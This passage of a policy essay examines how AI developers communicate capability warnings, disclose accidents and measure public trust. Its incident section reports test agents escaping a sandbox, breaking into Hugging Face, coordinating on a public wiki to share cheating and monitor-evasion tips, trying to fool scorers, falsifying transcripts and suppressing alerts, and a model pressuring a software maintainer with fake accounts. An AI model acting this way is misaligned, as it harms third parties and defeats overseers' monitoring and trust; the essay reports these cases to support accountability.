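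Others suspect that Anthropic's warning was a bid for favourable regulation, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that would cripple smaller ones. The investor and AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering. Anthropic asked for a law allowing the government to block unsafe releases, and large companies have benefited from seeing the secret review framework. But if the April warning was meant to win favourable treatment, it did not stop the government from taking Anthropic's own products off the market for 19 days in June.

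In August, Amodei rejected a different criticism, that warnings by AI leaders had turned the public against AI. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. He also thought that promises to cure cancer would no longer win people over, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". His remarks do not answer the charge that such warnings are advertising, because a warning can put off the public and still impress investors and business customers.

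There is reasonable evidence that Anthropic benefited from the attention, but no evidence here that it invented the danger. A company can profit from a true warning. Its motives are a good reason to check the warning, and whether people should act on it depends on what the check finds.

### How to make a warning credible

Outside confirmation helps most if it comes early. The UK AI Security Institute published its own tests of Mythos Preview within about a week. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* (2026) reported the institute's warning that its simulated networks had no active defenders. This assessment was more useful to a bank than the company's alarm or the sceptics' bets. Anthropic could have asked the institute to publish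 on the same day as its announcement, so that the first headlines would include an independent view.

Giving something up can also show that a company believes its own warning. *Against Credulous AI Hype* quotes Wiblin's argument that withholding Mythos Preview cost Anthropic dearly, because selling it could have pushed annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper replies that Wiblin gives no source for the figure and that the model may not have been ready to sell. The sacrifice was probably smaller than he thought, because Anthropic was short of computing power and sold a public version of a similar model nine weeks later. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release is better evidence of this kind, because the company had a product nearly ready and customers waiting.

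The third method is to make forecasts that others can score. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. Suppose a company gives a 70% chance that, by a certain date, anyone will be able to download a model that matches Mythos Preview on a named test. The forecast scores 0.09 if that happens and 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. One forecast proves little, but after twenty or thirty, outsiders could see whether the company tends to exaggerate.

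A warning that a capability will spread should define what counts as spreading. In April, Anthropic forecast that this would take six to eighteen months. OpenAI's Astra took less than five, so the forecast was too slow if one rival counts. If spreading means that attackers can use such a model freely, most of a year remains before the forecast period ends.

### Reassurance and silence

People who reassure the public also need evidence. After the Mythos announcement, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, which called fears of AI-driven attacks understandable "but misplaced" and fully autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". Its claim that criminals were mainly using AI to speed up familiar methods, such as phishing, was well supported. But in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them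 to.

That attack did not come from criminals, so it does not refute the whole analysis, and CSIS had said several times that things might change. Its practical advice also held up well. But readers could not tell from "for now" how long the reassurance would last. CSIS could have been more useful by naming the developments that would end it, such as the first autonomous attack on a real company.

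*Big bang, low bar* criticises commentators, including the editors of *Nature*, for dismissing grave risks from AI too easily. The worse the possible outcome, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For example, a 1% chance of losing $10 billion carries the same expected loss as a 50% chance of losing $200 million. Before dismissing a danger as speculative, a speaker would therefore need to show that it is extremely unlikely, or that nothing useful can be done about it yet.

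Silence can be as misleading. Bessent and Powell called their meeting privately, and the public learned of it three days later from unnamed people. The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the Treasury did not immediately respond, so bank customers heard that the meeting was urgent without any official explanation of what it meant for them. False rumours about RSA later spread in much the same way while Anthropic was preparing its lattice papers.

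An organisation can nearly always say something without revealing dangerous details. The Treasury could have announced that it had asked banks to check their defences against a new kind of tool, that it knew of no attack using it (if that was true), and that customers did not need to move their money. It could also have named a date for its next statement and kept to it even with nothing new to report.

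## Disclosing accidents and mistakes

An accident may already have caused harm, and the harm can get worse while the developer works out what to say. The developer has to decide whom to tell first, how soon, how much to say before it knows the cause, who should investigate, and when to correct its account. OpenAI faced all of these decisions in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

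### Whom to tell first

The first people to tell are those who can still limit the damage. The victim can shut out the intruder and replace stolen passwords, and whoever maintains the faulty software can repair it. Regulators and the police come next. Telling the public can usually wait a little longer, unless customers need to protect themselves.

Hugging Face found the break-in itself and handled it well. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, told the public that an autonomous AI system had got into part of the company's network. Hugging Face had already informed law enforcement. It promised to contact affected customers directly and advised everyone to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. It also said what it did not know, including whether the attack had reached customers' data and which AI model was behind it.

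OpenAI could not alert Hugging Face to the attack because OpenAI had not noticed it. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date, 2026 | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to similar activity in a hacking test; they decide not to stop it |
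| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software store; they rebuild it and tell its maker, JFrog |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, unnoticed by OpenAI |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
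| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then the FBI knew about the attack, according to a Reuters report cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

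Once OpenAI knew, it told the victim the same day and the public the next. The serious delay came earlier, inside the company. Staff had seen agents misbehaving for weeks, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

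### How soon the law requires a report

| Law | Deadline for the first report | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Mainly incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident happened | Serious safety incidents |
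| European Union, code of practice | 2 days | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| | 5 days | Serious security breaches |
| | 10 days | Deaths |
| | 15 days | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

The EU's AI Act requires only that developers report "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines. Officials do not have to publish any of these reports.

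KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack to California because nobody was hurt and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The exclusion is strange, because a test with the safeguards switched off is one of the more likely places for a dangerous accident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a better definition of an incident, which includes events that could have caused harm but did not.

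The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers an incident or learns of its model's role in it. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one that watches its models closely, unless the law sets a standard for monitoring.

### What to say before the cause is known

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its models had carried out the attack. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned a more capable unreleased model, and said that it had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. It called its findings preliminary and did not yet name the software whose flaw the agents had used to reach the internet, because the maker was still fixing it.

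The statement explained less well how OpenAI had found out about the attack. It said the company's security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July, but it did not mention the alerts in June and early July. OpenAI may not yet have connected those alerts with the attack, but it could have said that it was checking whether it had missed earlier signs, which most readers would want to know.

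It also gave no date for its full report. Three days later, AI executives were publicly demanding details, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI still had no timetable. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* shows that Hugging Face, the victim, was among those asking. On 28 July Reuters revealed that the agents had also got into systems hosted by another company, Modal Labs. OpenAI added a note that day about accounts on four other services, which it did not name.

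OpenAI had handled a much less serious mistake better in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The next day it published a short explanation, saying it had relied too much on people's immediate reactions to answers.

A longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained the causes. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. It had not tested specifically for flattery before release. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the other tests looked good and people in a trial seemed to like it. Outsiders could see the flattery but could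 not have known about the testers' doubts. By disclosing those doubts, OpenAI showed that the failure was partly one of judgement.

### Who should investigate

A company knows its own systems best but also has the most to lose from an investigation's findings. OpenAI wrote its own report and let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's.

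METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. In July, OpenAI had said the agents' motive for the attack was to get the solutions to the test, but METR found that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

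Hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to tamper with the marking. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Anyone investigating a future accident will have to consider whether the AI has altered the evidence.

OpenAI set narrow limits on the investigation. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It also did not assess how well OpenAI had responded. The researchers had six days on the premises, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report other than the general scope and terms. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also admitted that the wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators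 had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. He believes OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). That goes too far, since METR contradicted the company on the motive and OpenAI twice invited the researchers back to fill gaps in their data. But nobody independent examined why staff let the tests continue after 27 June, which is the part of OpenAI's account that most needs checking.

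METR later called for independent investigations into root causes, such as the training that had encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation could take months, but that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

The UK AI Security Institute had an accident of its own in July while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted, and published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October.

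Like OpenAI, the institute investigated its own test, but it also replayed the scenario to find out why the model behaved as it did. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. This is evidence against the explanation that the model thought no real person was involved. Anthropic published its own assessment, in which it called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Readers learn more from having both accounts, because a tester has a reason to blame the model and a developer has a reason to blame the test.

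The replays are a good reason to take three months over the full explanation, but they don't justify making the maintainer, or other organisations running similar tests, wait that long for the basic facts.

### When to correct the account

A developer should correct a mistaken statement as soon as it is sure of the error, and leave the original visible so that people can see what changed. OpenAI did this on 28 July by adding dated notes above its first statement. It explained that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that no model due for release had helped to break into Hugging Face.

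The second point was reassuring but incomplete. The August report disclosed that a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, had taken part in the separate attack on the company's own systems. This model had different final training, and OpenAI may not have established its role by 28 July. But anyone who relied on the July note would have underestimated how much the problem had to do with the next product.

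The August report also conceded that some early signs could have led to a faster response. It said that OpenAI's newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. It also showed that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings. As METR noted, OpenAI had already described earlier training incidents in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, though this was still 15 days after its first statement.

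OpenAI corrected its mathematics much faster. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The three were about 0.4% of the total, and withdrawing them did the company little harm. The mistake was also easier to deal with, because a published proof contains everything a mathematician needs to find the fault. After the Hugging Face attack, most of the evidence was on OpenAI's computers, so outsiders could rarely tell what needed correcting.

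### The incident that OpenAI did not disclose

On 4 September, Reuters and a group of independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over DseWiki, a little-used German website about programming. Over about two months the agents made more than 15,000 edits, using its pages to exchange tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup.

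Willison quotes a Reuters passage in which sources said that OpenAI officials had known about another incident for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then confirmed the incident but did not say when it had learned of it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

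This is a poor reason. A second incident of the same kind shows people that the first was not a freak event, and the owners of other small websites might have wanted to check their own pages. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the wiki, although the Commission would not say when it arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a website full of agents does not fit neatly into the code's categories of security breaches or serious harm. So even the strictest of the three systems left some doubt about whether the company had to report the wiki, and the public learned nothing through that system.

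On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which cases people hear about.

### Do people think better of those who confess first?

Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing something damaging about yourself before someone else can. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested this on 257 students in one mock trial and 148 in another. Some heard a damaging fact only from the opposing lawyer, while others heard it first from the side it harmed. The fact did less damage when that side raised it first, apparently because the admission made the side more credible.

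In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen similarly found that people rated a company as more credible when it disclosed a crisis itself than when another party did. But in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003), Dolnik, Case and Williams found that the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side was using the tactic on them. A company may therefore gain very little from a disclosure that looks calculated.

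These experiments mostly measured what people thought soon after reading or hearing about an invented case. They don't show how customers or regulators will treat an AI company months later, particularly if more incidents come out. They also compare confessing with being exposed, but a company deciding whether to disclose an accident may hope that nobody will find out.

Suppose, using invented figures, that admitting an accident would cost a company $10 million in lost business, and that being exposed after staying silent would cost it $25 million. Silence is then cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is below 40%. With AI agents the chance may well be higher, because they leave traces on other people's computers. The edits to DseWiki were public, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. This calculation counts only the company's own losses. Disclosure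 also lets other people protect themselves, which is a reason to disclose even when exposure is unlikely.

### Are the reasons for delay good ones?

Security is a good reason to withhold how an attack worked until someone has repaired the flaw, but seldom a reason to hide that the attack happened. A company can disclose an attack without giving all the details, as OpenAI did when its first statement described a flaw in a supplier's software a week before it named the product.

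A company with incomplete facts has reason to say less and to word it carefully, but not to stay silent, because the victim may need to act on what the company already knows. Early statements will contain some mistakes, as OpenAI's did about the agents' motive, but the company can fix them with a dated correction.

Legal exposure is the hardest reason to dismiss. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. It also says that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state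 wants a court to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices in question.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The case gives company lawyers some support for their caution, since a company that had published less would have given Bonta less to quote. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October admission that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts.

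But much of the complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding information. It says the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Concealment can therefore lead to a second accusation, which is easier for a jury to understand than a flaw in a software store.

Legislators could make it less legally risky for developers to be honest about accidents. American aviation has a confidential reporting system that protects pilots from some penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. A similar rule for AI could protect developers that report an accident within days, while leaving them fully liable to anyone they harmed and for anything they concealed. It would also need to cover near misses, which are the easiest incidents for a company to conceal.

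## Finding out what builds trust and what loses it

A developer may lose public trust by admitting an accident and keep it by hiding one, so the number of people who trust a company is a poor measure of how well it has informed them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that the aim should be for people to trust only those who are competent, honest and reliable, rather than to trust more, so they need evidence of who is. She doubted that transparency alone provides this evidence, because an organisation can publish a great deal that few people can use or check.

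DemocracySpot's *Between too much and too little* argues that constitutions separate powers so that citizens do not have to trust officials. Similarly, a public that fully trusted AI companies would have little reason to ask for outside assessors.

### How researchers measure trust

Most surveys measure trust by asking people about it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI companies by averaging people's scores on three questions. People first rate their trust in the companies from 1 to 7. They then answer "no" (scored 1), "not sure" (4) or "yes" (7) when asked whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits, and whether the makers of an AI can control all its current and future versions.

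Someone who rates the companies at 5, is unsure about profits (4) and doubts that anyone can control future versions (1) has an average score of 3.3, below the midpoint of 4. But that person might think the companies are entirely honest and doubt only their ability. A survey should report views of honesty and ability separately, because a company can respond to doubts about its ability with better engineering and to doubts about its honesty by letting outsiders check its claims.

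Another method is to make people choose between options. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal combined an aim (safety or innovation), an authority (government or companies) and a level (national or international). People picked safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Someone answering a rating scale can strongly favour both safety and innovation, but a choice shows which matters more to them. However, these choices measure which proposals people prefer rather than whom they trust.

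Researchers can also track how much people use AI, but use is a weak measure of trust in the company behind it. People may use a chatbot because it is free or because their employer expects it. The share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Yet in March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that people's views of AI were becoming more negative as their use of it grew.

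Familiarity with AI doesn't necessarily improve judgement either. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), one of the researchers behind a survey of 5,154 adults concludes that using AI seems to increase confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge". A more useful test of behaviour is whether people follow an AI system's advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong.

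### Where public opinion stands

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a larger February survey. The questions here are shortened.

| Question | US adults asked | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
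| Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 2,140, on 24–28 September 2026 | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | Labow |
| Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 5,119, on 17–23 February 2026 | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
| How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | The same 5,119 | 59% have little or no confidence | Pew Research Center |
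| How confident are you that the US government will regulate AI effectively? | The same 5,119 | 67% have little or no confidence | Pew Research Center |
| Which party do you trust more to handle AI? | The same 2,140 | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither | Labow |

Confidence in the government's regulation of AI seems to depend heavily on who is running the government. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in that regulation rose from 54% to 74%. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Overall distrust of companies was 59% in both years because a 6-point rise among Democrats offset a 7-point fall among Republicans.

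About as many people thought AI was moving too fast in September as in February, although OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in between. In May, 71% thought so (YouGov, 2026). Pollsters word their questions differently, so these results could hide a small change, but they show no sign that the attack changed many people's views on speed. Many people may not have known about the attack, as Engagious's focus groups suggested.

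Most Americans also favour restrictions, at least when pollsters do not mention the drawbacks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that nearly three-quarters of adults support slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds support an immediate pause until developers have proved that advanced AI is safe. Fewer might agree if the question mentioned a delay to new medicines. When asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, people ranked technology companies fourth, behind national regulators and two kinds of scientific organisation.

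In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, people preferred safety to innovation everywhere except China, where the difference was not statistically significant. Their preference for government over company self-regulation was weaker, at only about 3 points overall. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese people favoured government, Brazilians slightly favoured the companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender and education, but the survey was online, so it probably missed many poorer people in India and South Africa.

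Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who trusted technology companies were about as likely to support regulation as people who did not. A company that wins the public's trust should not expect people to want fewer rules for it.

### Does admitting bad news cost trust?

Polls can show that trust has fallen but rarely why. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups that see different messages, so any difference between the groups probably comes from the messages. Most of the relevant experiments are not about AI.

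| Strategy | Evidence from AI | Evidence carried over from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting bad news | Mostly about people who admit using AI, which is a different question | Vaccines and nuclear power |
| Openness in general | Little | Government |
| Outside audits | Trust labels on AI products | Reports on public services |
| Regulation and company promises | Which rules people prefer, and whether companies kept promises | Oversight of nuclear power |
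| Warnings about a product | Experiments with chatbots | Vaccines and official statistics |

The best-known experiments on candour come from the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested messages on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read vague reassurance about a vaccine, while others read a clear account of its good or bad features. A clear account of bad features made people less willing to have the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to have it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

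Health officials therefore faced a choice between vaccinating more people now and keeping the public's trust for later, but vague statements helped with neither. A developer might face a similar choice between selling a new model and being believed about the next one. The comparison isn't exact, because the health officials were recommending someone else's product, while a developer profits from its own.

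*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) gives enough detail to show how large such effects are. In April 2021, the researchers recruited British adults who had not yet been vaccinated. One group read a text, adapted from the National Health Service's website, that encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines safe and effective. Another read a balanced version that gave the frequency of side effects, admitted uncertainties and corrected likely misunderstandings.

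Readers rated the persuasive text's trustworthiness at 5.28 and the balanced text's at 5.39 on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference of 0.11 is tiny compared with the typical spread of about 1.4 points (an effect size of 0.08) and could be due to chance. Readers of the two texts were also equally willing to be vaccinated.

The balanced text gained more trust among vaccine sceptics than it lost among supporters. Before reading, people rated their belief that the vaccines were safe and effective, averaging 5.3 out of 7. The researchers' statistical model implies that for someone at 3.9, the balanced text was more trustworthy by about 0.18 of the typical spread, while for someone at 6.6, it was less trustworthy by about 0.08. If people respond the same way to balanced accounts of AI, developers have more to gain from them than health officials did, because most Americans already have little confidence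 in AI companies.

In a second experiment, about a new nuclear power plant, people found the balanced text more trustworthy than the persuasive one, but the persuasive text led to more support for nuclear power. So a company that tested two announcements and chose the one that produced more support could be choosing the one people trusted less.

Candour also means not exaggerating doubts. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that people trusted the US health authority less after reading wording that stressed uncertainty where scientists largely agree. But *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) found that a confident official claim lost more trust than a cautious one when conflicting information followed.

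### Does openness in general build trust?

*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combines 49 studies of government transparency and finds an average positive effect of 0.13 on citizens' trust. If that figure is a correlation, as is common in such reviews, transparency accounts for less than 2% of the variation in trust. The effect was weaker when governments published information online, and when they were open about how they made decisions.

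Openness can also improve an organisation's conduct. Open Government Partnership's *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (2018) combines 56 studies and finds that transparency slightly reduces corruption, and reduces it more when governments publish financial information or use digital channels. Online publication seems to build less trust than other kinds of transparency but reduce corruption more. This comparison is tentative, because the two reviews draw on different studies and may define online transparency differently.

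There is good reason not to judge a system card by whether it reassures the public. Readers may find something alarming in it, but a company that knows outsiders will examine its tests has more reason to run them properly, and the public benefits from that even if nobody's opinion changes.

### Audits, regulation and promises

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for private auditors, cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies assessing themselves, and even to direct government testing. This does not show that an audit would make them trust the company, since some may want an audit because they expect it to find something wrong.

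The closest AI experiments test labels that vouch for a product's trustworthiness. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one study in which such labels increased trust and another in which they did not, possibly because labels matter most for products people consider moderately trustworthy. People don't need a label on a product they already trust, and few would believe one on a product they deeply distrust. A favourable report may therefore do little at first to increase trust in an AI company with a poor reputation.

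Evidence from public services is more encouraging. *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?* combines 75 studies and finds that information about how well services perform tends to have a stronger effect when a third party provides it. This supports letting assessors such as METR publish in their own name. However, readers of an AI assessment may wonder whether the developer could cut parts of it, which is rarely a concern with school reports.

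There is much less evidence on how a new law or a company's promise affects trust in AI developers. Lundgren and Tallberg measured which rules people want, not whether those rules would change their opinion of the companies. There is better evidence on whether companies kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023. The average score for helping outsiders find and report problems was 34%, and half of the companies scored zero, so if these promises did raise trust, some of it was misplaced.

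### Warnings about AI, and people who admit using it

Experiments with chatbots show that warnings can lower people's trust in a product without much changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A label that only identified it as AI made no clear difference. Labels that warned about flattery or its effects lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people.

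People noticed this warning but mostly took the advice anyway, so a developer would still have to fix the flattery. The developer might miss this if it measured only stated trust, which might make people seem more careful, or only behaviour, which might make it seem that nobody had noticed the warning.

A more specific warning did better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tested an interface that pointed out an AI agent's manipulative tactics as people interacted with the agent. People who used the interface changed their beliefs less than those who didn't. The researchers then told both groups the agent's actual goal, but the group that had used the interface still rated its advice lower, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. By O'Neill's standard, this loss of trust was a good result, because the agent did not deserve to be trusted.

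But trust in AI in general fell in both groups, so honest developers can lose trust because of another company's bad product, whether or not anyone exposes it at the time. Companies therefore share an interest in outside checks.

Journalists sometimes cite a different line of research as evidence that honesty about AI reduces trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 people. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% when the designers admitted using AI. Softer wording, such as saying a person had checked the work, did not prevent the fall.

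These experiments are about people who may seem to have taken a shortcut by using AI. Everybody knows that an AI company uses AI, so its equivalent admission would be that a test had failed or a safeguard had a gap. But Schilke and Reimann's finding that trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the use of AI probably does apply to AI companies, and it agrees with the earlier courtroom experiments on revealing a damaging fact first.

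### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked students how 45 invented news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. Bad news, such as a cover-up, had a much larger effect than good news, such as a year without safety problems. The only event that raised trust substantially was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down. None of the outside assessors now working inside AI companies has such power.

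Later researchers found the pattern less consistent. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people also interpreted events according to what they already believed. White and Eiser (2005) found that the imbalance depended on how specific the information was and how dangerous the hazard seemed. Slovic's claim is a good warning for a company that runs something people already fear, but it doesn't hold for every kind of news.

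Some of the imbalance may also be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people think a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful company has a serious accident in 5% of years, and a careless one in 30%. After an accident, the chance that the company is careful falls from 50% to 14%. After a year without one, it rises only to 58%, because careless companies also avoid accidents in most years. A company that has had an accident would need six years without another to get back to 50%.

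Stronger evidence would restore trust sooner. If careful companies pass an outside inspection 90% of the time and careless ones only 15%, a single pass would bring the chance that a company is careful from 14% back to 50%. An inspection that nearly every company passes would hardly help. This may be why a board that could close the plant impressed Slovic's students, since a careless company would be unlikely to accept one.

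The AI experiments don't settle whether Slovic's claim is right, because they mostly measure losses of trust. To test it properly, researchers would have to compare the effects of good and bad news of similar importance, such as an assessor confirming or rejecting the same safety claim, and measure trust again months later to see which effect had lasted.

### A study around a release

A developer could fill several of these gaps with a study when it next releases a major model. It should pay an outside survey organisation to run the study, and agree beforehand that the organisation will publish the questions, the planned analysis and the results.

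1. Two months before the release, ask a representative sample, including people who never use AI, how honest, competent and reliable they think the company is. Ask the same about a rival and about AI in general.
2. On the day of the release, give each person one of four short accounts of the model at random. All four describe its benefits. One adds the known failures, another adds an outside assessor's verdict, and a third adds both.
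3. Repeat the questions immediately, after a month and after six months.
4. Give people a few tasks with advice from the model, some of it wrong, and record whether they follow it.

The study has to be large because the effects are probably small. By the usual standards of proof, each side of a comparison needs about 15.7 people divided by the square of the effect size. Detecting an effect size of 0.1 therefore takes about 1,570 people on each side, or 3,140 in total. Half the sample reads about the failures and half reads the assessor's verdict, so the same people can serve for both comparisons. If a quarter of them drop out over six months, the organisation needs to recruit about 4,200.

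The survey should also test whether people's trust is well placed. After reading, respondents could rate several of the company's real claims, half confirmed by outside assessors and half disputed by them. The invented results in this table show why the average can mislead.

| Account that people read | Trust in confirmed claims (1–7) | Trust in disputed claims (1–7) | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
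| Benefits only | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.75 | 0.1 |
| Benefits and failures | 4.7 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

By O'Neill's standard, the second account is much better because its readers could tell the sound claims from the doubtful ones. A marketing department would choose the first because its average is higher. The developer should commit to using the gap as its measure before seeing any results, or it will be tempted to prefer the average.

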